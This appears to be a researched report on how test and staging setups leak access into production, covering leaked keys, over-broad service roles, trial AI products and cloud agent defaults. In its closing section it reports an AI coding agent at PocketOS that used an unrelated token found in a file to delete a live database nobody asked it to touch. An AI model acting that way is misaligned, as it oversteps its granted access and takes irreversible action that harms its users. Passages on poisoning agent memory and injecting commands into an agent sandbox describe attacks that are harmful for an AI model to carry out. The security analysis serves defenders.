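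The 2.3% rate for open heap dumps dates from years after the change, and there is no comparable figure from before 2017, so nobody can tell how much exposure fell. Wiz also does not break down the open copies by version, which would have helped separate old defaults from settings that developers had changed.

#### The 2026 flaw

A safe default also has to work as intended. On 23 April 2026 Spring disclosed a critical flaw, CVE-2026-40976, in Spring Boot 4.0.0 to 4.0.5. The advisory, Spring's *Default security filter chain has no authorization rule with Actuator* (2026), says that the default web security could fail and let strangers use every endpoint. An application was vulnerable only if it met four conditions:

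- It was a web application of the servlet type, the traditional kind in Java.
- It had no security rules of its own and relied on Spring's default.
- It included Actuator's automatic configuration module.
- It did not include Spring Boot's separate health module.

Version 4.0.6 fixes the flaw. Because of the second condition, it affected only developers who had relied on the default instead of writing their own rules. The flaw was in the login, not in the settings that decide which endpoints exist, so a heap dump should have stayed closed unless somebody had opened it, which is a good argument for having two separate barriers.

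### MCP Inspector

MCP Inspector, a debugging tool for AI developers, has a similar history. It is Anthropic's official program for testing MCP servers, so the developer of the retailer's connector might well have used it. It consists of a page in the developer's browser and a proxy that passes messages between that page and the server being tested. If the server uses stdio, the proxy has to start it on the developer's machine.

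In versions before 0.14.1, the proxy started programs without checking who sent the request. *CVE-2025-49596 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes the result as remote code execution, meaning a stranger could run commands on the developer's computer. The proxy's ordinary work required it to start programs, so the missing login check was enough to give strangers this access.

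Zealynx's *CVE-2025-49596* traces the flaw to an assumption that the local network could be trusted. That assumption is less safe than it seems, even on a laptop. A developer may work on a shared network in an office or a café. The browser also runs code from every website the developer visits, and that code can sometimes send requests to other programs on the same machine. The laptop may also hold keys to production, as it did for the retailer's developer, so a break-in can expose production systems as well as the test server.

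The fix added authentication between the page and the proxy. Developers who update get this protection by default, but old copies remain open, as with Actuator. GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) dates the advisory to 13 June and credits Rémy Marot of the security company Tenable, while Zealynx credits Oligo Security with the disclosure.

The evidence of harm is much weaker for MCP Inspector than for Actuator. The assessment in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) lists no known exploitation, whereas the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the TeleMessage flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 1 July 2025. MCP Inspector's flaw has a severity score of 9.4 out of 10 and TeleMessage's has 5.3, though the scores use different versions of the same scale. MCP Inspector's flaw lets an attacker run commands on a machine and so take complete control of it. TeleMessage's flaw lets an attacker read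 a heap dump, which its score counts as a limited loss of confidentiality. That scoring makes sense for the server itself, but it can badly understate the damage when the heap dump contains keys to other systems.

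## Leaked credentials that keep working

A leaked credential can do harm long after somebody closes the port, page or file that exposed it. Anyone who copied it can use it from any machine until the issuing service stops accepting it.

Suppose the furniture retailer's developer signs up for a trial of a parcel-tracking service. The service issues an API key, a random string that a program sends with each request. The developer pastes it into a settings file and uploads the project to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, so that a colleague can help. The trial goes well and the company starts paying for the service. The account that held made-up parcels now holds customers' addresses. The key hasn't changed, so every copy of it now gives access to live data.

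Like most plain keys, this one has no expiry date and no record of the environment it was meant for. The payment company Stripe is a partial exception, since its live keys start with "sk_live". That prefix helps people and scanning software recognize a live key, but it doesn't stop a thief from using it.

Deleting a leaked key from a file does little good, because GitHub keeps earlier versions of a project. *How Bad Can It Git?* (Meli, McNiece and Reaves, 2019), the first large academic study of the problem, searched new public files for almost six months and found that 81% of the leaked keys were still there after 16 days. Some developers had deleted a key from the current version, but none had rewritten the project's history, so the key was still in the older version. Newly uploaded text appeared in GitHub's search after a median of 20 seconds, which leaves almost no time to correct a mistake.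 Experienced developers leaked keys about as often as others.

A key can also become public without anyone uploading the source code. Many websites use a build tool to combine their scripts into one file, a bundle, for the visitor's browser. The source code may refer to a key only by name, which is safe on the company's server, but a badly configured build tool replaces the name with the key itself. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) examined about 10 million websites and found 1,748 working keys for 14 services. Most were in JavaScript files, often in bundles. One company told the researchers that a former developer had exposed credentials "either accidentally or for testing", and that the flaw carried over when the company built its current platform from a copy of the old code.

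### GitGuardian's count

The most widely quoted figures come from GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). GitGuardian sells software that finds and manages leaked credentials, so it benefits if companies believe the problem is large and growing. It scans public GitHub commits for strings in known key formats and uses machine learning to recognize less distinctive secrets, such as passwords. Another model removes likely false alarms. The company reran this process on its data back to 2021 to make the years comparable.

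Counts of leaked credentials depend heavily on filtering. Demir and colleagues' scanner flagged about 2 million strings on websites, but fewer than one in a thousand worked, mainly because its pattern for GitHub keys also matched ordinary tracking codes. GitGuardian reports about 99% precision for its own filter, based on internal tests, but its headline figure counts strings that look like secrets, whether or not they still work.

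GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Commits grew faster, by 43% to 1.94 billion, so secrets per commit fell by about 6%. The record total comes from the growth in code and doesn't show that developers became more careless. GitGuardian also reports that the number of secrets per repository was stable, partly because GitHub now blocks some recognizable keys at upload.

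GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. It attributes the gap to teams being less careful with private code and planning to remove the keys later. But the comparison probably exaggerates the difference in care. The internal repositories presumably belong to GitGuardian's customers, and a company's main codebase has more places for a key than the small experiments common on public GitHub.

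GitGuardian also examined private code servers and stores of container packages that their owners had accidentally exposed to the internet. About 10,000 of the 80,000 credentials it found there still worked. For databases and other storage, 32% of the credentials in containers worked, compared with 4% of those on the code servers. A container is often the version of a program that a company runs, so it is more likely to need a working credential.

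Direct evidence of credentials crossing between environments is scarce. Among the policy breaches that GitGuardian recorded at customers of its credential-management product, 60% involved secrets kept too long and only 1% involved "cross-environment" secrets, presumably ones shared between test and production. That category may be undercounted, since software can detect such a secret only if it has a record of which environments use the secret.

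### How long leaked keys work

GitGuardian retests keys that worked when it first found them. Its latest results cover four years of leaks:

| Year of detection | Approximate age at the retest | Still working |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3 to 4 years | 64% |
| 2023 | 2 to 3 years | 66% |
| 2024 | 1 to 2 years | 70% |
| 2025 | Up to 1 year | 77% |

GitGuardian retested the 2022 group in January 2026, and the ages in the table assume that the other groups were retested then too. The percentages cover only secrets that GitGuardian could test and that worked at first, so the 64% figure for 2022 is not a share of everything leaked that year. GitGuardian also considers about 10% of working secrets low-risk, such as tokens for sandboxes and test environments.

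Owners have had less time to cancel the newer keys, so the rising percentages do not show that owners are getting slower to respond. It is fairer to compare groups at the same age. Nearly 70% of the 2022 keys still worked in January 2025, and 66% of the 2023 keys still worked a year later. That difference could be a small improvement or a different mix of keys. If the four groups are otherwise similar, owners cancel about a quarter of leaked keys in the first year and few after that.

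A second vendor also found many old keys that still worked. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) is based on a snapshot of 224 million public repositories from August 2025. When the company tested the keys in July 2026, 543,699 still worked, or about one for every 400 repositories. Half of those had been public for more than two years, and the oldest dated from 2009. The typical leaked key may stop working much sooner, since the count excludes any key that its owner cancelled before the test.

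Demir and colleagues, who had no scanning product to sell, found that keys stayed on websites for 12 months on average. After they warned the owners, the number of keys visible on the sites fell by 50% within two weeks, but the number that still worked fell by only 26%. Many owners had removed the key from the page without revoking it, so the service would still accept it from anyone with an old copy of the page.

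Revoking a key breaks every program that depends on it, and the owner may not know which programs those are. GitGuardian analyzed data stolen in Shai-Hulud 2, a malware attack on developers' machines in late 2025, and found that each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. Almost six months after Demir and colleagues' warnings, fewer of the keys worked than after two weeks, but more of them were visible. The researchers think owners had accidentally published them again, which would happen if a site's build settings still contained the original mistake.

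### Keys in connector settings

GitGuardian found 1,275,105 leaked credentials for AI services in 2025, up 81% from 2024. They made up about 4% of all the secrets it found. Much of the growth came from services that had few users a year earlier, such as DeepSeek, which accounted for 113,000 of the credentials. GitGuardian also added many detectors for AI services that year, so it may now recognize credentials it used to count as generic secrets.

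GitGuardian found far fewer secrets in MCP configuration files, which connect agents to tools. Those on public GitHub contained 24,008 unique secrets, and GitGuardian confirmed that 2,117 (8.8%) worked. About a third of the working secrets were for three web search and data services, where a thief could mostly run up a bill. Another 14%, roughly 300, were connection strings for PostgreSQL databases. A connection string can contain a database's address, username and password, so a stranger may need nothing else to read the data. GitGuardian does not report how many of these databases held real data.

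Setup guides help explain how the keys get there. The host must supply a stdio server's keys when it starts the server. According to GitGuardian, guides for popular MCP servers show the key in the host's configuration file, and examples for PostgreSQL include a full connection string with a password. The user replaces the placeholder with a real key, and the connector works. Some hosts keep this file in the project folder so that a team can share its connectors. The next upload publishes the key along with the code unless somebody has told Git, the version-tracking software, to ignore the file.

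For Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, Oliveira and Fiser examined the code and documentation of 19,402 MCP servers. Of these, 48% recommended putting keys in a ".env" file, a plain-text list of settings usually kept next to the code. The alternative was to write the keys directly into the configuration file. They call both methods insecure, which is fair because an attacker who gets into the machine can read the keys either way. But a ".env" file that Git ignores is much safer against leaks through GitHub than a configuration file that the team shares, so the 48% is not an estimate of how many servers leak keys.

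GitHub's command-line program stores its token more safely by default, in the operating system's password store. Oliveira and Fiser could not find a way to make Claude's desktop app fetch keys from such a store, so they wrote a script to do it. Few users are likely to do the same. Most guide writers also have little choice but to ask for a long-lived key. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or tokens, while only 8.5% used OAuth.

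Agents have also created some new places for keys to leak:

- **Saved approvals.** Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks before it runs certain commands, and users can choose "don't ask again". If the approved command contains a password, the saved approval can contain it too. The security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets from such approvals in 1,994 public repositories, according to Smith (2026), in *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*.
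- **Debug messages.** A skill is a package of instructions and code that an agent can load for a particular task. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) covers 17,022 skills, of which 520 (3.1%) had credential problems. Most of the vulnerable code simply printed a key while running. On a developer's screen this helps with debugging, but agent software passes printed text to the language model, and a user may then be able to get the key by asking for it.

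Even after a skill's author removes a leaked key, other people's copies of the skill can still contain it.

### Whether AI-assisted commits leak more

GitGuardian reports that 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code in 2025 leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, used these figures to claim that AI tools had doubled the leak rate. GitGuardian's data isn't enough to establish that the tool caused the difference, and the company stresses that developers remain in control of what they commit.

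The 1.5% baseline appears to be the number of secrets per hundred commits, since 28.65 million secrets divided by 1.94 billion commits gives 1.5%. A single commit with ten keys would therefore count ten times. The 3.2% also conflicts with GitGuardian's monthly figures for Claude Code, which peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, or 3.1%. A yearly average cannot be higher than the highest month, so the company must have calculated the two figures differently. By December the rate had fallen to 13 per 1,000, about the same as for human commits.

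Commit size could account for much of the gap. From April, Claude Code's commits were about twice as long as the average human commit, so twice as many secrets per commit would be the same rate per line. *Agent or Human?* (2026) also found that Claude Code changed more lines per file than people did in the same repositories, so the difference in size is not due only to which projects use it. By the end of the year, the differences in commit size and leak rate had both disappeared. GitGuardian links the fall in leaks to the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, but the rate had already peaked in August.

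The users and their projects differ too. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026) followed 5,346 developers who adopted Claude Code. In the month of adoption, the number of programming languages they worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9, and they also worked on more repositories. Someone starting a project in an unfamiliar language probably has new services to connect and new keys to handle, and might leak more keys even without an agent.

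A project's size can matter as much as the tool. *Secret Leak Detection in Software Issue Reports using LLMs* (2024) counted secrets that developers had pasted into bug reports. Its data show about 0.12 leaks per repository for small projects and about 0.31 for both the tiniest and the largest. That gap is bigger than the one GitGuardian found between Claude Code and everyone else.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) offers a better-matched comparison because its human changes come from the same period and from repositories where agents were also active. It covers pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can review before accepting. Code that looked like a hardcoded credential appeared in 2.2% of human pull requests and 0.9% of those from five AI agents combined. Claude Code's rate was 3.3%, but that was only about eight of its 241 pull requests. Its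 pull requests were also far longer, with a median of 495 changed lines against 52 for humans.

Claude Code may well have leaked more secrets per commit in mid-2025, but there is no good evidence that it leaked more per line, or that AI agents in general leak more than people. Kraishan's data cover well-known projects and end in July 2025, and GitGuardian's data end in December 2025, so neither dataset covers the coding agents of late 2026.

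### Microsoft's 38-terabyte link

Some credentials let their creator limit where and how long they work, but the creator can set those limits too loosely, as happened at Microsoft. In July 2020 its AI researchers published image-recognition code on GitHub, with a link for downloading the trained models from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, which lets anyone who has the link use the storage without logging in. The token's creator chooses which files it covers, what a visitor may do with them and when it expires.

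Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, published in September 2023, describes how far the link exceeded its purpose:

| Setting | What the download needed | What the link allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The model files | The whole storage account |
| Permissions | Reading | Reading, overwriting and deleting |
| Expiry | A date that could be renewed | October 2051 |

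The link covered the whole storage account, which also held 38 terabytes of private files, including backups of two employees' computers with passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. A link limited to the model files would have exposed none of this, even with no expiry date. The link also allowed users to overwrite files, and the models were in a format that can run code when someone opens it. An attacker could have replaced them with malicious versions, which other researchers would then have downloaded from Microsoft.

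The first version of the link was due to expire on 5 October 2021. The next day, somebody extended it by 30 years, perhaps because the download had stopped working. Without that change, the link would have stopped working more than 20 months before Wiz found it in June 2023. Even then, the private files would have been exposed for over a year.

Microsoft's administrators could not easily have noticed the link, because the creator's own computer signs this type of token and Azure keeps no record of it. The storage account still looked private in its settings. Cancelling the link meant replacing the account's main key, which disabled every other link signed with that key.

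Microsoft (2023) says its own scanner had detected the link, but the finding was wrongly marked as a false alarm. It disabled the link two days after Wiz's report and concluded that no customer data had been exposed and no other internal services were at risk. It now recommends that such links last an hour or less. That works for a program that can request a new link, but not for a public download page. Wiz's advice to keep public files in a separate storage account fits this case better, because even a link with full access to that account could not have opened the employees' backups.

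## Test accounts and service roles that reach live data

An intruder can get into production without a leaked key by breaking into a test system that already has access to live data.

Suppose the furniture retailer keeps a second copy of its order system for trying out changes. Developers protect the copy lightly because they think of its orders as fake. It could still be linked to the live system in several ways:

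- Staff use the same accounts and passwords on both systems, so a password guessed on the copy also works on the live one.
- No firewall separates the two, so anyone who controls the test server can try to log in to the live database from it.
- The test server has a service role that can read live orders, because a developer once needed realistic data and nobody has since removed the permission.

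Any of these links makes the live system depend on the security of the test copy. Whoever created the link may have had a good reason, but the link usually stays in place after that reason no longer applies.

### Capital One's firewall role

In March 2019 an intruder began copying credit card applications from Capital One, a US bank that stored them in Amazon's cloud. Court and regulatory documents on the breach, which involved no test system, show in unusual detail how much one service role can expose. The role belonged to a web application firewall, a program that filters requests to a website.

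A server in Amazon's cloud gets temporary credentials for its role from an internal address called the metadata service. Krebs on Security (2019) explains that the firewall's misconfiguration let the intruder trick it into relaying requests to that service. The FBI agent Martini (2019), in *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)*, describes three commands in a file that the bank later found on GitHub:

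1. The first obtained credentials for the firewall's role.
2. The second used the role to list the bank's storage folders, of which there were more than 700.
3. The third copied files from the folders that the role could read.

The copied data probably covered tens of millions of applications. They included about 120,000 Social Security numbers and 77,000 bank account numbers.

A firewall has no obvious need to read credit card applications, and judging by the bank's logs, this one didn't use its permission to do so. According to Martini, the role did not normally list folders. Between 1 January and 20 July 2019, it opened one of the stolen files only once, during the theft. Capital One could probably have removed the role's access to these files without breaking anything. Krebs on Security reports that the role could read every file in every folder, but Martini refers only to "certain" folders.

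The credentials were temporary, which would have limited the damage from a single leak. That helped little here because the intruder could request new ones from the metadata service. AWS later made such requests harder for intruders, but that change does not reduce the permissions of a role that has too many.

*In the Matter of Capital One, N.A* (2020), an order from the OCC, the US regulator of national banks, found that Capital One began moving its computing to the cloud around 2015 without first setting up an effective way to assess the risks. Its internal auditors then missed numerous weaknesses, and its board failed to act effectively on some of the concerns the auditors did raise. The bank neither admitted nor denied these findings. The findings don't mention the firewall's role, so they explain only in general terms why nobody had corrected it. An unnecessary permission, like a missing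 login, causes no errors, so somebody has to go looking for it.

Capital One learned of the theft on 17 July, nearly four months after the thief first copied data, when a stranger emailed to say that the bank's data seemed to be on GitHub. When the OCC (2020) announced an $80 million penalty, it also faulted the bank for not correcting its deficiencies in time.

### T-Mobile's labs

T-Mobile's 2021 breach started in a test environment. According to the FCC's *In the Matter of T-Mobile US, Inc* (2024), a settlement between the US communications regulator and the company, the intruder entered a lab by impersonating a legitimate connection to a piece of telecommunications equipment, after what appears to have been months of scouting. The intruder then guessed the passwords of some servers and moved from there into a second lab.

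In the second lab, the intruder scanned the network again and tried password spraying, which means testing a few common passwords on many accounts. This gave the intruder access to other environments that contained database backups, and the intruder copied data from them. Sievert (2021), T-Mobile's chief executive at the time, gave a shorter, consistent account in *The Cyberattack Against T-Mobile and Our Customers*, writing that the attacker got into "our testing environments" and used brute force and other methods to reach servers with customer data.

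The stolen data included names, birth dates, Social Security numbers and driver's license numbers. The groups the FCC lists add up to about 56 million people, but T-Mobile used a figure of 76.6 million when it settled a class action. The settlement cost $350 million, according to SecurityWeek's *Washington Attorney General Sues T-Mobile Over 2021 Data Breach*. T-Mobile also paid the FCC a $15.75 million penalty for this and later breaches.

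A lab for telecommunications equipment should not have had a route to backups containing customers' Social Security numbers. Stronger passwords would have slowed the intruder, but a firewall blocking that route would have protected the backups even from someone with the right password. It is unclear whether the backups were in production or another test environment, but they held real data either way.

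Neither T-Mobile nor the FCC has explained why the route existed. The Washington State Attorney General's Office later alleged in a lawsuit that the company had known about certain vulnerabilities for years. The FCC and T-Mobile disagreed about whether the company's security broke any rule at the time.

The settlement's terms suggest one possible reason. T-Mobile must now record every port it opens in the firewalls between parts of its network and, from the third year, the business purpose of each. Without such records, an administrator who finds an old connection can't easily tell whether anything still depends on it. Leaving it open is safer for the administrator, because closing it might cause an outage.

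T-Mobile must also take reasonable steps to separate production from other environments, and may not permanently keep "covered information" outside production. The FCC defines that term narrowly, as information about a customer's service, such as the number of lines on an account. Read literally, the ban would not apply to a test database that held only names and Social Security numbers. The 2021 theft included only a limited amount of covered information.

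### Microsoft's old test application

The intrusion that Microsoft detected on 12 January 2024 began in November 2023 with a guessed password. Microsoft attributes it to Midnight Blizzard, its name for a group that the US and UK governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service.

The password belonged to an account in an old test tenant. A tenant is an organization's directory of users and applications in Microsoft's cloud, and this one was separate from the corporate tenant that Microsoft's employees used. The account lacked multifactor authentication, a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. Midnight Blizzard tried only a few passwords on a limited number of accounts and sent its attempts through ordinary home internet connections, which helped it avoid lockouts and alarms.

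The group used this account to take over an old test application with elevated access to the corporate tenant. *Microsoft Breach* (Robbins, 2024) explains how an application in one tenant can have access to another. The application's main record stays in the tenant where a developer created it. Any other tenant that admits the application has a local identity for it, with its own permissions. A new password added to the main record also works for the local identity, so anyone who controlled the test tenant could log in to the corporate tenant as the application.

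Once inside, Midnight Blizzard created more applications and a new corporate user to approve them. It then used the old test application to give the new applications access to mailboxes, and read Microsoft employees' email.

Robbins, of the security company SpecterOps, argues that the test application was very likely as powerful as the corporate tenant's top administrators. Microsoft does not name the application's role in its account, but only a few roles let an application grant this kind of access to others. The group may therefore have been able to do much more than read email.

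Multifactor authentication would probably have stopped the guessed password from working. Microsoft stresses this and says its current policies would require it if the same team set up the tenant today. The more serious mistake was letting the test application access the corporate tenant. Without that access, the guessed password would have opened only an old test tenant. An attacker who took over the application another way, such as with a leaked key, would also have reached the corporate tenant.

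Microsoft does not explain what the application was for or why it still had this access. A rule for new tenants does not cover an old one unless somebody applies it there too. Microsoft has since removed many unused tenants. Such permissions were also hard to see. When Robbins wrote in February 2024, the administrators' website listed the applications that held permissions but did not name the permissions or show which tenant an application came from. Administrators could find both in the raw data through their browser's developer tools, but few people would look there without a specific suspicion.

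### The McHire test account

McHire is a website that many McDonald's franchisees use to screen job applicants. Applicants chat with Olivia, an AI chatbot made by Paradox.ai. In mid-2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry got into the site through a Paradox.ai test account whose password was "123456".

The account belonged to a test restaurant with no real applicants. But when the site fetched a chat, it did not check whether the applicant had applied to the restaurant requesting it. Each chat had a number, and the researchers could open chats from real restaurants by changing the number in a request.

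Krebs on Security (2025) reports that this made 64 million records accessible, including names, email addresses and phone numbers. The researchers opened only a handful to confirm the problem. Paradox.ai acknowledged the findings but said that its other clients were unaffected and that no Social Security numbers were exposed.

The test account and the live applicants' chats were on the same system, separated only by a faulty check. Nobody had logged in to the account since 2019, and the company admits that it should have closed it. Closing it would have kept the two researchers out, but the faulty check would presumably still have let the manager of any real restaurant read the same chats. The flaw had nothing to do with the chatbot's language model, and an ordinary job site could have had the same one.

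### Access passed on by AI products

An AI product can also become a way into other companies' systems. Drift, an AI chat product owned by the sales software company Salesloft, chats with visitors on its customers' websites. Many customers had given Drift OAuth access to their Salesforce accounts, where they kept sales contacts and support requests, so that it could save information from its conversations.

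Between 8 and 18 August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to export data from these Salesforce accounts. Google's threat researchers estimated that more than 700 organizations were potentially affected. Salesforce accepted the tokens as it would have from Drift, so the attackers didn't need to break into Salesforce or guess any customer's password. They also searched the exported data for passwords and cloud keys, which people often paste into support requests and which could give access to systems that Drift had never connected to.

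Salesloft later traced the theft to its own GitHub account, which an intruder had access to between March and June. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens. Even a customer with excellent security could have lost data. Its best protection would have been giving Drift narrower permissions, since a product that saves new contacts may not need to export every old support request.

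In April 2026 Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, disclosed a breach that began at Context.ai, the maker of an AI office assistant. A Vercel employee had connected the assistant to a work Google account. According to Vercel, an attacker who had compromised Context.ai used that connection to take over the employee's account and then reached some of Vercel's internal systems. The attacker could read any environment variables not marked as sensitive, and customers often store keys in these settings.

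Context.ai said that Vercel was not a customer. The employee had signed up individually and granted every permission the product requested, which Vercel's Google settings apparently allowed. Vercel itself may never have decided to trust Context.ai. The retailer's connector reached live data similarly, through a choice that seemed to affect only one person's work.

These two cases differ from McHire, where somebody left a test account open. Drift was a finished product that customers used in production, and neither company called the stolen permission a test credential when describing the theft. The Vercel case is closer to environment drift because someone tried out a product, which might seem a private experiment, using an account with access to company systems.

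### Default roles for new agents

Cloud companies also create broad permissions for their customers so that a new agent works on the first try. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an AWS service for running agents, has a command-line starter toolkit that packages and uploads a developer's agent. According to AWS's *Runtime Permissions*, the toolkit automatically creates a role for the agent unless the developer names an existing one. AWS advertises this feature as "Instant Setup".

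Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the role and found that many of its permissions covered the customer's whole AWS account. An agent with this role could:

- read and change the stored conversations of every other agent in the account;
- run code through any code interpreter, a sandbox in which agents run programs, including one with more powerful permissions of its own;
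- start any other agent;
- download any container image in the account's registry, including images that had nothing to do with agents.

To open another agent's conversations, an attacker would need the identifier of its memory store, which is hard to guess. Unit 42 used one agent's role to download another agent's container image and found the identifier in a text file inside. With it, an attacker could read the target's conversations or plant false information for the agent to use later.

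Unit 42 calls this "Agent God Mode", which overstates it. The permissions it describes cover AgentCore and the container registry, not everything in an AWS account, and the attacker must first take control of one agent. A rule in AWS's documentation also lets only AgentCore, acting for the same account, assume the role, so an outsider could not simply claim it. Unit 42 showed what an attacker could do and did not report any actual theft. Still, a company that runs a harmless demonstration beside an agent that handles customer complaints would not expect the demonstration to expose the complaints agent.

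Unit 42 reported the problem in November 2025, and AWS clarified its position in January 2026. AWS did not dispute the main finding. It told Unit 42 that the automatically created roles do not follow the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the permissions it needs, and "should never be used in a production system". It also added a warning to its documentation that the roles are for development and testing.

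AWS's reply is consistent with its advice elsewhere, but it leaves the developer to replace the role at the right moment. That moment is easy to miss if a demonstration agent gradually goes into live use, as the retailer's connector did. AWS could instead have given each new agent access only to its own memory and image. That would take more work to build because the toolkit would have to identify which resources the agent uses, though it has often just created them itself.

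The policy in AWS's documentation still allows an agent to download every container image in the account. A production example on the same page limits access to one agent's images. The documented policy does not include the permissions over conversations, code interpreters and other agents that Unit 42 found, perhaps because Unit 42 examined a different version. AWS now recommends a newer tool for new projects, but installing it does not by itself narrow the roles that the old tool created.

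#### A way into the sandbox

*A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026), research by the security company BeyondTrust, describes how an attacker might gain an agent's permissions through a flaw in AWS's software for building AgentCore agents. The flaw was in a function that let an agent install software packages in its code interpreter. The function checked each package name for five dangerous characters but not for line breaks, so an attacker could put a command on a second line and the sandbox would run it.

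AWS fixed this in April 2026. The researcher, Sergio Garcia, then bypassed the fix by hiding a command inside square brackets, which are allowed in package names. A second fix followed in July.

The commands ran inside the sandbox, as the agent's own code would have. But if the customer had attached a role to the code interpreter, the attacker could also obtain that role's temporary credentials, much as the Capital One intruder had obtained the firewall's. The harm would then depend on what the role could do. If the role could read live data, the sandbox was not cut off from production, however well it contained the code.

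This flaw would not by itself have given an attacker the broad role that Unit 42 studied, because a code interpreter and the agent that uses it have separate roles. The two findings could still matter together, because an agent with the broad default role can use any code interpreter in the account. An attacker who controls that agent could look for an interpreter with a more powerful role.

### Trial AI products and abandoned test applications

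The OAuth grant to Context.ai's assistant was a standing permission, like the access that Microsoft's old test application held. Multifactor authentication gives limited protection once such a permission exists, because the user completes it when signing in to approve the application, and the application can then keep using its token without the user present. Microsoft warns that attackers use OAuth applications to keep their access even after losing the account they first broke into.

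Both permissions were also far too broad for an experiment. People trying out software tend to grant whatever permissions it requests, since refusing might stop it from working, and they rarely narrow them later. Forgetting about the software or deleting the app from a laptop doesn't cancel the permissions.

The differences affect who can find and fix the problem:

| | Abandoned test application | OAuth grant to a trial AI product |
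|---|---|---|
| Who protects the application | The company itself | An outside vendor |
| Who can approve its access | Usually an administrator, if the access is powerful | Often any employee, unless the company restricts it |
| Whether anyone uses it | Probably not | Perhaps every day |
| What one break-in can expose | One company's data | The data of every customer whose tokens the vendor holds |

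Microsoft advises administrators to look closely at permissions attached to identities that are no longer in use. That should find an abandoned test application, but it would have missed Drift, which customers were using at the time of the attack. An AI assistant may also read thousands of messages in its normal work, which can hide a theft. The activity at Capital One was easier to distinguish from normal use, because firewalls don't usually list folders.

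A vendor also has reasons to ask for more access than a test application would. An AI assistant is more useful if it can search all of a person's email and files, and its maker may not know in advance which ones they will ask about. Limiting this access can therefore make the product worse, whereas an abandoned test application can lose all its access without anyone noticing.

The company can delete its own test application and any data in it. It can revoke a vendor's access just as quickly, but that doesn't erase the email and files the vendor has already copied.

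## Agents that cross from staging to production themselves

An agent can also cross from staging to production by itself in the middle of a task, without an attacker and without its user deciding to move anything. In the earlier routes, a person moved the tool or key into production, or an intruder exploited a connection that somebody had left in place.

In the clearest case, at a company called PocketOS, the agent seems to have gone through five steps:

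1. It met an obstacle, a credential that did not work in staging.
2. It looked for another way to finish the task.
3. It found a different credential in a nearby file.
4. It apparently guessed which environment its next command would affect.
5. It took an action that its user could not undo.

People use coding agents largely because of the first two steps, since an agent that stopped at every error would save little time. The danger comes from the agent's access. It often runs on a developer's own machine, where it can read the developer's files and send requests to other systems. A forgotten key on that machine was always a risk, but a developer whose staging login failed would be unlikely to search unrelated files for a key to something else.

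### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 it hosted this software on Railway, a cloud hosting company, and used Cursor's built-in coding agent with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane. The agent was doing a routine job in staging when it hit the credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the disk storage attached to a service on Railway, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion required a Railway token, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains.

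The agent then sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface other programs use to give Railway instructions. The request contained the token, the command "volumeDelete" and the volume's identifier, a string of letters and digits. Nothing in the request specified an environment. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the live database. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

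The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to pick up rental cars from businesses that no longer had any record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The newest customers were missing from the restored database, though the payment system was still billing them.

The agent called Railway's API directly instead of using an MCP server or another purpose-built connector. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab recommends the company's own connector, which uses short-lived tokens and lets the customer choose which projects the agent can reach. Abdelwahab also says that the connector's fixed list of tools makes it impossible for an agent "to go rogue". That can be true only of what the agent does through the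 connector, because an agent that can also read files and run commands can call the API without it, as this one did.

#### When it happened and what was lost

Crane posted on Saturday 25 April that the deletion had happened the previous afternoon. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page also give 24 April. ABC News treats Saturday as the day of the incident, probably because Crane posted that day.

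*'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, ABC News, 2026) reports that Crane announced the recovery of the data on Sunday 26 April. Tom's Hardware dates the announcement 27 April, possibly because of a time zone difference. PocketOS was therefore without its recent data for about two days.

Two shorter times appear in the coverage. PocketOS had been waiting roughly 30 hours for an answer about recovery when Crane wrote the post, and the restoration took 30 minutes after Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacted Crane. It is unclear when Cooper learned of the problem. Crane's post quotes a reply from Cooper on X, apparently soon after the deletion, but later in the post Crane complains that Cooper had not responded publicly. Once the data were back, Crane praised Cooper for stepping in "the moment he found out".

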